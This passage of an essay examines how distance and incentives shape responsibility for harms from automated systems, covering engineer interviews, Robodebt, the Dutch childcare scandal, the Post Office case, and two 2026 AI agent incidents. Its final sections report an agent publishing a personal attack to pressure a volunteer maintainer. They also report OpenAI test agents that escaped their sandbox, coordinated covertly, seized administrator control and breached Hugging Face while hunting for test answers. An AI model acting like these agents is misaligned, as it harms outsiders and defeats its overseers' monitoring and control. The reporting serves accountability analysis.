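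One of these developers noted that server-based deepfake apps could filter nude pictures, since the images passed through the company's machines. A company that runs an agent on its own servers likewise has more control than these developers did. It can block a use or cut off a customer, so it has less reason to claim that it can't control what people do.

### Engineers who objected

Many engineers notice a harm and try to stop it. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected 115 survey responses in 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. They asked about ethical concerns with any software, not only AI. The most common concerns were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). Concerns were harder to resolve the more they called the organisation's goals into question.

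| What the concern was about | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A safety simulation for construction cranes seemed wrong | The company investigated and found a data-entry error |
| A feature | An app would track workers' locations on their personal phones | The manager shared the concern but rejected a fix as too much work |
| A whole product | An engineer suspected that a telecoms product served government surveillance | He cut back his effort, believing he had no power over a product already in use |
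| The business itself | The company made payday loans | The engineer thought raising the issue would amount to asking the founders to close |

Another engineer had to write a feature that rounded down the coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. He had lost belongings in a flood himself. He proposed a third answer, "check further", for houses on the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. He knew about the harm, cared about it and had a solution. The feature went ahead without his change because he lacked authority, not because of moral distance or diffusion of responsibility.

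Money and immigration status affected what people thought they could risk. One interviewee no longer needed his salary because he had received a life insurance payout after his father died. Another explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they lose a job and don't quickly find a new one. Some respondents said a friendly boss made it harder to object, and one said working remotely made it easier because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Similarly, participants in Milgram's obedience experiments obeyed less when the experimenter left the room.

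Some engineers did get their way. When managers wanted to rush out an update to hospital software, one engineer refused to work on it and told them to discipline or fire him, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. A researcher worried about surveillance told his managers that his team was too small for the harder task of identifying strangers, and steered the project toward checking whether two photographs showed the same person. Resignation had mixed results, with one company hiring a replacement and one client cancelling the project.

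Widder and colleagues recruited people who had ethical concerns, so anyone who had never noticed a harm, or had stopped caring, had little reason to respond. Their survey therefore can't be used to estimate how common objectors are. Widder and Nafus did not limit their interviews to people with concerns, which may be why they met more people who thought preventing harm was someone else's job. Both studies also rely on self-reports. Respondents may remember themselves as braver or more helpless than they were. They may also misjudge what influenced them, as Darley and Latané's students did when they sincerely denied that the presence of other bystanders had affected them, although the experiment had measured that effect.

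### Workers who explain a machine's decisions

In the reverse situation, people meet those affected by the system but have no control over it. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who used AI in healthcare, finance and management. Few if any of the systems were full AI agents, since they mostly made or recommended single decisions, but the workers were in a similar position to an operator who has to answer a tenant's complaint.

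The six doctors still made the final decision and wanted to know when the software was likely to be wrong. The five bank employees used systems that approved or refused loans, and had to tell customers the result. One described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and all he could do was apologize. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. They could tell from experience that the system had missed something, but they had little means of recording the exception or changing the result.

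Lee and colleagues use the term "accountability-authority asymmetry" for situations where workers remain answerable for outcomes that a machine has largely decided. The asymmetry may persist even when workers have the formal power to overrule the system. A recruiting director said that his team usually followed the AI's recommendation, and that anyone who disagreed had to explain why to the others.

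The bank employees still seemed to care, as they wanted to know what a customer could change to get a different answer. Unlike the translation engineer, they met the people affected in person, but that did little for a customer the system had refused. Having the rent agent's operator meet tenants would probably help just as little if the operator could not withdraw a notice.

Interviews with 16 people can reveal a problem but not how common it is. All the bank employees used the same kind of system, so it is hard to separate the effects of the AI's role from those of working in a bank. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a similar result from a multi-year field study in banking, recruitment and biotechnology, where employers also expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made. When workers could not keep learning from the people they spoke to, the duty to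 explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer.

### Whether the job is an excuse

*Excuses, excuses* (2025) argues that a developer's role does not justify unthinking work. It starts from the contradiction that developers are central to the AI business, yet nobody treats them as moral agents, which lets them build "thinking machines" without thinking about their own responsibilities. The paper draws on the philosopher Arthur Applbaum's work on adversary roles, such as that of a trial lawyer, in which people claim permission to do things that would otherwise be wrong. It then compares what developers have told interviewers with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum associate with the problem of many hands.

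The rest of the argument in *Excuses, excuses* follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a moral agent is more than the holder of a role. According to the paper, the interviews show that developers already see themselves as responsible for more than their role, but they lack a community that could examine their choices, and often a workplace that would let them act on their judgement. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, the lead author adds that companies benefit from treating developers as replaceable "code monkeys", and that developers don't have to take themselves seriously as moral actors as long as society doesn't.

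One reply is that individuals cannot fix what their employers control. The engineer with the flood-insurance fix, for example, did not need an ethics course. The New Atlantis article *Making Coders Moral Is Not a Good Enough Answer to AI Ethics* makes a similar point in its title. Widder and colleagues conclude that teaching engineers to spot problems is not enough, because engineers also need collective power to get those problems resolved.

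The reply limits what a developer can owe, but it does not excuse everything. A developer needs less power to find out about a problem and speak up than to change a product. The translation engineer could have told his users that nobody had tested the demo for bias. It is harder to say what a developer owes after the employer says no. Thompson holds that people who say they had no choice usually did have choices, though unpleasant ones. Resigning is far more unpleasant for someone who would have to leave the country than for someone with savings. Interviews can show what would have happened if a developer had refused, but not how much a person ought to sacrifice.

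### Regret, exercises and an open letter

Surveys of developers who were not chosen for their concerns would help show how common disengagement is. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a 2024 survey of 421 developers, conducted for researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. IT Brew also reports that most would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position.

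Moral disengagement suppresses self-reproach. Regret is a form of self-reproach, so in at least half of these developers the suppression was not permanent. Many apparently expect to comply anyway. Their concern may be weak, or they may fear for their jobs, and answering yes to either question doesn't show which explanation is right.

One group exercise suggests that developers' concern can change even when their power does not. *Machine learning for precision medicine* describes a series of design tasks given to developers of medical AI. In the earlier tasks, the developers discussed patients mainly in terms of the data their care produced. When the last task asked them to imagine being patients themselves, they began to say "I", and some named specific ways they might work differently in future. This supports the idea that proximity distance affects how builders think, but the researchers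 recorded only what people said in the exercise, not what they built afterwards.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That is too many people for builders to be generally indifferent. But the signatories were self-selected, and the letter concerns the speed of AI development, so it gives little indication of whether they would notice a fault that gets a tenant evicted. The use of an open letter to the government also fits what the objecting engineers described. An employee can do little alone about competition between companies, whereas a government might act on all of them at once. Signing alongside 1,100 others also leaves an engineer less exposed than arguing alone with a client.

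### Whether coding agents change developers' sense of responsibility

Developers now also use agents to write software. In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 philosophical papers on AI agents. They list as an open question whether long reliance on coding agents makes developers less able or less willing to notice ethical problems.

An agent that adds a feature also determines how long the software keeps personal data, whether it logs that data, and whether a blind person can use the new page with a screen reader. These choices look like technical details, and if a developer approves the whole change without noticing them, nobody may have made them deliberately. In the chain Widder and Nafus describe, someone further up or down had usually written the code and could in principle be asked about it. With a coding agent, the closest person to an author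 may be the developer who approved the change, and that developer may have read only part of it.

An experiment could test this by having developers build the same feature, one that involves a choice about personal data, with and without an agent. Researchers would count how many developers raised the choice, then ask the rest whether they had noticed it, because failing to notice the choice is a different problem from noticing it and not raising it.

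## Official inquiries into automated government decisions

Official inquiries can demand emails and question witnesses under oath, so they can often establish whether people failed to notice a problem or noticed it and kept quiet. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined an automated programme that claimed back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. The commission issued 380 notices demanding information or documents, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses.

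Official inquiries can use emails to check what people remember. Two officials who helped devise the Robodebt scheme testified that they had not known of the legal advice against it. The commission concluded from emails that both had seen the objections, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). The officials may honestly have forgotten, since the emails were about eight years old, but an interviewer without the emails would have had only their word.

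Inquiries have weaknesses too. Governments set them up after something has gone badly wrong, so they don't examine similar departments that dropped a bad idea in time. Emails reveal far more about what people knew than about what they felt, so a commissioner usually has to infer motives from conduct.

### How averaging produced false debts

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered debts, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for the related policy and law. By law, a person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a year. Human Services had long compared the two sets of figures, but treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Its staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacting recipients and, if necessary, asking employers for details.

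Robodebt replaced most of that work with a calculation. A letter told the recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the computer spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. If the recipient had received more benefit than the averaged income allowed, it treated the excess as a debt.

Suppose somebody is unemployed for 13 fortnights and claims benefits, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. They declare everything correctly and owe nothing. Averaging spreads their A$26,000 across the whole year, as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 (a simplified rule), the computer calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,525 in total. The calculation would have been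 right for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

In 2014, before the scheme began, Human Services staff compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed. That figure does not show the size or direction of the errors, but after this finding the department should not have treated an average as proof of a debt.

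The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through 866,857 reviews of past payments. After the full launch in September 2016, Human Services sent 20,000 letters a week, starting about as many cases each week as its staff had once reviewed in a year. According to the Royal Commission, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging by late January 2017.

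The scheme also moved the burden of proof to recipients. They had to document earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some of their employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and people who never received them could still get a debt and a 10% penalty. In the 2015 pilots about 60% of people did not respond, far more than the budget allowed for. Officials could have predicted from this that averaging would become the normal method, but they kept describing it as a last resort.

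The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. Some of these people may have owed money, but the department never established how much.

### What the departments did with legal doubts

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the commissioner found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. But in January 2015, Social Services sent Human Services its objections. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, forwarded them to two colleagues with the words "DO NOT FORWARD", then removed all mention of averaging from a draft brief for ministers.

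The final brief warned that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed it on 20 February 2015. By 3 March, the proposal being prepared for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed and did not mention averaging. Cabinet approved the proposal, which by then also included an assurance that the department would not change how it assessed income.

The doubts returned in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many plainly wrong debts and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry. Social Services asked one of the lawyers behind the 2014 advice for a new opinion, which supported averaging as a last resort. Officials sent the Ombudsman the new opinion and at first withheld the old one. When he pressed them, they supplied both but gave a false explanation of why the two differed.

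The secretary of Social Services then signed a letter telling the Ombudsman that the scheme was lawful. He did not know about the 2014 advice and had not asked whether any existed. The Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight in his report, and both departments cited that report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful. Each party could point to another's assurance, though none had independently checked the law.

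Other warnings reached people who could have acted on them. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because averaging did not prove them, and Human Services recalculated those debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services draft advice that the method was not permissible. The department never had the advice finalised, and its secretary said she did not learn of it until November 2019, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*. That month the government, facing a Federal Court case, stopped raising debts based on averages alone.

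Robodebt only partly fits Thompson's pattern, in which some people know of a defect and others have the power to fix it. Cabinet lacked information because officials withheld it. But by 2017, senior officials in both departments had the legal objections and daily reports of the damage, as well as the authority to ask for independent advice.

### Findings against individuals and what followed

The commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the secretary of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Campbell had called her silence an oversight. The commission also found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the legal warning had disappeared. It accepted that Marise Payne, the Minister for Human Services in 2015, and Renée Leon, a later secretary, were among those who had reasonably relied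 on others. Leon's chief lawyer had repeatedly assured her that the scheme was lawful.

A public service disciplinary inquiry found that Campbell had breached the service's code of conduct 12 times, for instance by failing to seek legal advice (The New Daily, 2024). In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission finished investigating six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. Its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Withnell intentionally misled Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

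Neither faces prosecution on these findings, because key admissions they made to the investigators are inadmissible in a criminal court. The powers an inquiry uses to find out what happened can therefore make it harder to punish anyone for it.

The agency cleared the other four, including Morrison. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, it blamed shortcomings in the departments for his failure to realise that the advice was misleading. Whether conduct was corrupt is a narrower question than the one the Royal Commission had asked, so a person cleared of corrupt conduct can still have failed to ask an obvious question. But Morrison (2026) argues in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the agency's findings also show his evidence about averaging was not untrue. Investigators can disagree about what a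 minister should have understood, even with access to the documents.

Recipients have obtained more through civil litigation. In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, after evidence from the Royal Commission led the claimants to reopen the case.

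### Discretion moves from caseworkers to designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) described this kind of organisation 14 years before Robodebt's full launch. Officials in a street-level bureaucracy deal with individual people and have considerable discretion over each case, whereas in a system-level bureaucracy software makes the routine decisions, and systems analysts and software designers become the key actors. Bovens and Zouridis asked who would control the discretion of these analysts and designers, and how difficult cases would still get a fair hearing.

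Under the old reviews, an officer who saw that a recipient had been out of work for half the year could call the employer. Robodebt's designers decided once, for everyone, how to handle such cases. They also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. That decision affected everyone who got a letter, more people than any one caseworker could affect by refusing to take calls.

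Some staff still handled cases and saw what was wrong. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to Campbell in January 2017. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns. Much like the bank employees whom Lee and colleagues interviewed, Taylor could recognise a bad decision but could not change it.

Robodebt does not fit the theory perfectly. Its software consistently applied a rule that the law did not contain, whereas Bovens and Zouridis thought that computers had almost perfected the implementation of the law. Programmers were also not the key actors. Compliance managers proposed averaging in a June 2014 memo, two years before the online system existed, and ministers wanted the savings. The term "system designer" therefore has to include whoever sets the target and approves the rule, or investigators who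 rely on it will examine the wrong people.

### Did officials care too little, or have too much to lose?

Much of the scheme seems to have been designed by people who had stopped thinking about recipients. Nobody consulted outside welfare organisations beforehand. Officials used behavioural research to steer people online, but the commission found no sign that they used any to predict how a poor or ill person would react to a sudden demand for thousands of dollars. The penalty was called a "recovery fee", an example of Bandura's euphemistic labelling. By July 2017 the responsible minister knew of at least two suicides in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. The deaths led to reviews of individual cases but not of the scheme.

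These are signs of bureaucratic distance. The Royal Commission seems to have agreed, since it recommended that senior staff spend time serving the public in front-line jobs.

The rival explanation is that officials knew enough and acted because of budget targets, career incentives or fear. The evidence for it is more direct. The team that invented Robodebt was under growing pressure to do more reviews, and the commission described a culture in which people felt they had to "just get it done". Officials drafted a brief for Campbell on the disappointing 2015 pilots but did not send it. An official had described in evidence a fear of delivering bad news, which the commission thought was one possible reason. In 2017 the department hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, which nearly finished a critical report, but Campbell decided that it should not be delivered. The commission inferred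 that the department's chief lawyer did not recommend independent advice because she knew her superiors did not want it.

People who no longer saw anything wrong with what they were doing would have had little reason to hide it. Concealment suggests that officials expected someone to object, though it doesn't show that they felt guilty.

Comparing the same people at two dates also helps to separate the explanations. In January 2015, Wilson received a strong warning against the proposal, was concerned and told her secretary about it. The commission accepted that she did not know averaging would go ahead, but concluded that she avoided enquiring too closely because the minister wanted the scheme. It found that two years later she decided to withhold the 2014 advice from the Ombudsman. In 2017, the lawyer who had helped write that advice wrote nearly the opposite, under what the commission considered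 pressure from a colleague. By then, both departments had a public scheme to defend, which they had not had in January 2015. Neither woman had become more distant from the recipients, who were if anything easier to see in 2017 because their stories were in the news every day.

The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* lists several managers at Social Services who opposed the proposal in 2014 and 2015. They worked in policy jobs at head office and were no closer to recipients than the people promoting the scheme, but they had more legal expertise, and their branch wasn't the one that had to find more debts.

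None of this rules out moral disengagement. On Bandura's account, people who have caused harm have more self-reproach to suppress, so disengagement could have grown as the complaints came in. Ministers' talk of recovering money from the undeserving would have made disengagement easier. But the inquiry did not measure self-reproach, and incentives are enough to explain the concealment. Distance is more useful for explaining why the letters and the online system were so badly suited to the people who had to use them. But their design also had a partly financial motive, because every phone call the letters prevented saved staff time.

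The commission thought the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality had become apparent by early 2017. According to the Australian Government's response to the report, the department carried out 220,439 reviews in the first online phase and 928,751 in the phases after it. About four-fifths of these reviews therefore began after the problems had become apparent, when ignorance was no longer a good excuse.

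### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and made many of them repay tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath in 2020. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned in January 2021. At the time, it estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the number of recognised victims later rose well above that.

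The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to select applications for checks. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model used applicants' nationality, Dutch or not, as an indicator, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax authority still held records of 1.4 million people's dual nationality that it did not need. The regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021.

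Software did less of the damage than in Robodebt. The model was used to choose whom to check, but officials decided what to demand, and many families came under suspicion because a fraud team was investigating their childcare agency. Officials then applied the law on an all-or-nothing basis, so a parent who had failed to pay a small part of the childcare costs could lose the whole year's benefit. The highest administrative court accepted this until October 2019. This is close to what Villegas-Galaviz and Martin call principlism, the blind attachment to rules. It is better evidence for bureaucratic distance than most of what the Australian inquiry found, because the judges upheld the demands for years even though they had no savings target to meet.

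The rival explanation also has support here. Benefits fraud by Bulgarian gangs caused a political outcry in 2013, and officials were under pressure to be strict. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority wrote in a memo that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice.

### The Post Office and its software supplier

The British Post Office case is closer to a company running an agent, because a private firm, Fujitsu, supplied the accounting software, Horizon. The software showed false shortfalls in the accounts of local branches, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran them, making them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.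 As with Robodebt, the burden of proof fell on the people with the least information. Courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and subpostmasters could not inspect Horizon.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and some less senior Post Office employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*. The difference between knowing and should have known matters for judging moral distance, because someone who knew and let a prosecution proceed has more to explain than someone who never asked.

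The first volume of the Post Office Inquiry's report covers the human impact and compensation, so it does not settle which individuals knew what. When it appeared, the company's chair, Nigel Railton, rightly said that "lots of people made choices over two decades", but he did not name them. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the final report would appear in September 2026 at the earliest and that police were waiting for it before recommending charges. Compensation has moved faster, with over £1.2 billion paid to 9,100 people by the time Post Office published *We apologise unreservedly*.

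### What applies to companies that use agents

A letting company could repeat several of these mistakes without breaking any rule specific to governments. Its AI rent agent could treat a tenant's silence as an admission, as Robodebt did, and the notices could leave out a phone number to save staff time. The software maker could assure the letting company that the payment matcher works, then cite the company's satisfaction as evidence when selling to others. Preventing this would require someone to ask who had compared the agent's notices with bank records.

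Some of the Royal Commission's remedies would also work in a company. One would require officials to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had not, which would make it harder to avoid unwelcome advice by leaving it in draft. Others would give front-line staff better ways to report problems and let outside experts examine the rules that automated systems apply. Having managers do front-line work would reduce their distance from the people their decisions affect, but it would do little about the pressure of a savings target. The commissioner also warned that preventing another Robodebt would depend on the government of the day, because culture is set from the top.

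A government department needs authority from a statute to demand money, and Australia's Robodebt scheme collapsed largely because it had none. But a company's powers over a tenant come mostly from a contract and housing law, so an unfair automated process may be lawful. Australian officials also had duties to cooperate with an Ombudsman and to take account of tribunal decisions, while a private landlord's staff usually have no equivalent duties.

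Most companies will never face an inquiry like these. A public inquiry can demand evidence from private firms, and the Horizon inquiry questioned Fujitsu's staff, but governments rarely set one up, and only after great harm. A hundred wrongful notices spread over 2,000 letting companies would be very unlikely to prompt one. Without an inquiry, investigators would have to rely on whatever records the companies had kept or a court made them disclose.

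In October 2014, the two Australian departments discussed averaging at meetings without an agenda or minutes. An AI agent, by contrast, can log each step it takes, but the log would not record why a manager chose the agent's target or who decided not to test the agent.

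## Reports on two AI agent incidents of 2026

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer, and in July agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing broke into another company's systems. Most of what the public knows about the people behind these agents comes from the programmer's blog, OpenAI's own reports and journalists' sources. The programmer, OpenAI and the journalists all lacked the investigative powers of the Robodebt commission.

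### An agent attacks a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. An AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun offered the project a small speed improvement. Shambaugh turned the code down because matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions. He had also reserved the task for beginners, and had spent longer writing it up than he would have needed to do it himself.

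The agent then looked up information about Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word post that tried to shame him into accepting the code. In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worked out the timing from the account's public activity. The agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning. The attack appeared eight hours in, and an apology followed during the same stretch, but the attack stayed online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw across the internet sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog rather than to his posts.

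The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Until then, the agent had kept running and offering code to other projects. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account stopped posting.

During those six days, nobody could make the operator explain anything because nobody knew who it was. Shambaugh contrasts this with a mistake by the news site Ars Technica, which attributed AI-invented quotations to him in its coverage of the story. The site withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Readers knew the reporter's name and employer, so they knew whom to complain to. The operator had almost no chance of being blamed, and so had less reason to take care.

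### How the operator ran it

In the statement, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a newly released program for running AI agents, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. A model company looking for abuse would therefore have seen only part of the agent's activity, whether or not the operator intended this.

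The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had it set its own reminders to check for comments and answer them, and told it to blog often, since reading the blog was easier than getting messages. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually handed the decision back with something like "you respond, dont ask me". An operator who told the rent agent to stop asking before it sent notices would be in the same position, able to stop any notice but unaware of it. The operator of the bug-fixing agent had partly chosen not to know, like the deepfake developer with the crash reports.

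OpenClaw stores an agent's personality in a plain text file called the soul document. This agent's document said that it was a "scientific programming God" and that it should not stand down when it was right. The one firm rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by "Everything else is fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was. It contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

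The file had other authors besides the operator. OpenClaw's makers had supplied a default version that encouraged the agent to have opinions and to rewrite the file as it learned, and the operator could not say when the line about not standing down had appeared. The model companies also contributed to the attack, since one of their models presumably wrote it. But the operator had the most direct control and could switch the agent off. A comment from the agent's account overlooked this option when it argued that an operator can do little to correct an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt.

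### Three explanations and their odds

Shambaugh gives odds for three accounts of how the post came about.

- The agent wrote and published it without instruction or approval (75%). It posted too fast and too steadily for a person, its style differed from the operator's, and it made no further attacks, as a troll might have done.
- The operator ordered the attack, or saw it coming and approved it (20%). The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours, stayed silent for six days and may have invented the whole statement, including the soul document.
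- There was no agent, or a person prompted a chatbot by hand (5%). Nothing like this had happened before, and people are known to pose as bots.

These judgements are Shambaugh's alone, and he was the victim, though he also presents evidence against his preferred explanation. The first explanation covers two different cases. The operator may have written a combative personality and failed to monitor the results, or the file may have changed gradually as the agent edited it. Shambaugh suspects a mixture. An operator who wrote "Don't stand down" could have foreseen a quarrel more easily than one who never saw the line.

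On these odds, there is a one in four chance that the operator's central claim, that they did not direct the attack, is false. No one has verified the claim. The operator's statement includes the words "I did tell it what to say", but a "not" is apparently missing, since the operator denies directing the attack in the same passage.

### The operator's statement and Bandura's list

Several of the operator's remarks resemble the mechanisms of moral disengagement that Bandura described, but each has a more innocent reading.

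| What the operator said or did | What it resembles | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Called the project a "social experiment" | Euphemistic labelling, or moral justification | That was the plan from the start |
| "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to post the attack | Displacement of responsibility | Nobody else can fully explain the agent's output either |
| Did not read the post before it went out | Disregard of consequences | Nothing had suggested that this post needed checking |
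| "I'm sure the mob expects more" | Attribution of blame to the critics | Angry strangers really were attacking the operator |

The second row fits Bandura's account only loosely because the operator shifted responsibility to a tool rather than an authority, which is closer to making the computer a scapegoat.

If the operator ordered the attack, the statement was a lie told to escape other people's blame, and we can learn little from it about the operator's own conscience. If the statement is honest, what the operator did in the six days after the attack is better evidence than anything in it. The agent had reported the hostile reaction, and the operator answered "you should act more professional". The operator therefore knew about the reaction and needed nobody's permission to act. As far as anyone knows, the operator had no salary or deadline at stake. Fear of exposure might explain why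 the operator stayed anonymous, but not why they left the agent on, since an anonymous person can switch off a program without revealing anything. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it.

That looks like weak concern for the person harmed. Distance may have weakened it, or the operator may never have had much. Diffusion of responsibility is a poor explanation because the operator had no colleague they could have expected to stop the agent instead.

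### What people at OpenAI knew, and when

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the test's answers. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

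In August OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, from which the human side can be put in order.

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages through a shared service, and saw forbidden internet access | OpenAI's chronology gives no response |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
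| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the service | They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of; testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A new alert showed unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Staff investigated and began to stop the tests |
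| 20 July | Hugging Face recognised credentials that OpenAI had found among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its models were probably involved |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role publicly |

By 27 June, at least two groups of people at OpenAI had seen agents leaving messages for one another. But the leaders who handled the 5 July response were not aware of the message board or its significance, according to both the company's report and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They thought they were dealing with a compromised piece of software and responded accordingly. The agents were back on the internet on 8 July.

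On 17 July, OpenAI's staff wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer, which they probably would not have done if they had suspected their own models. Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how they found out three days later, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and Hugging Face replied that it already had.

The on-call staff had some reason to let the test continue. A test of hacking ability should produce activity that resembles hacking, so an alert from one is weak evidence that something is wrong. But the responders had also noticed a stronger sign, which was that agents meant to work alone were cooperating. If they had stopped the test then, it would have ended two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several such signs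 or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes more cautiously that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

All three alerts concerned OpenAI's own systems. None indicated that outsiders were being harmed, and Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the harm. The limits of the monitoring distanced staff from the victims, since staff could not feel concern for victims they didn't know existed.

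OpenAI could have known more, because it already had software that read models' recorded reasoning and flagged trouble, but it used this mainly on internal coding work and much less on research. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour, so they should do well when tested on the same incident.

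### Warnings before the incident

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprinted the opening of the Times story.

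Reporters had seen the messages, which makes the messages better evidence than a recollection. Only the workers' accounts support the claim that nothing changed afterwards. The emails warned about monitoring in general, and the published extracts don't suggest that the employees foresaw an attack on another company. But inadequate monitoring is the weakness that OpenAI later began to fix.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times story, includes OpenAI's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company took every safety report and concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it had kept improving its security but needed to do so faster, and had slowed some of its AI development. The reply is a general assurance both there and in The Straits Times' English summary, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing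 enough about security* (2026), and neither summary reports that OpenAI disputed what the executives wrote.

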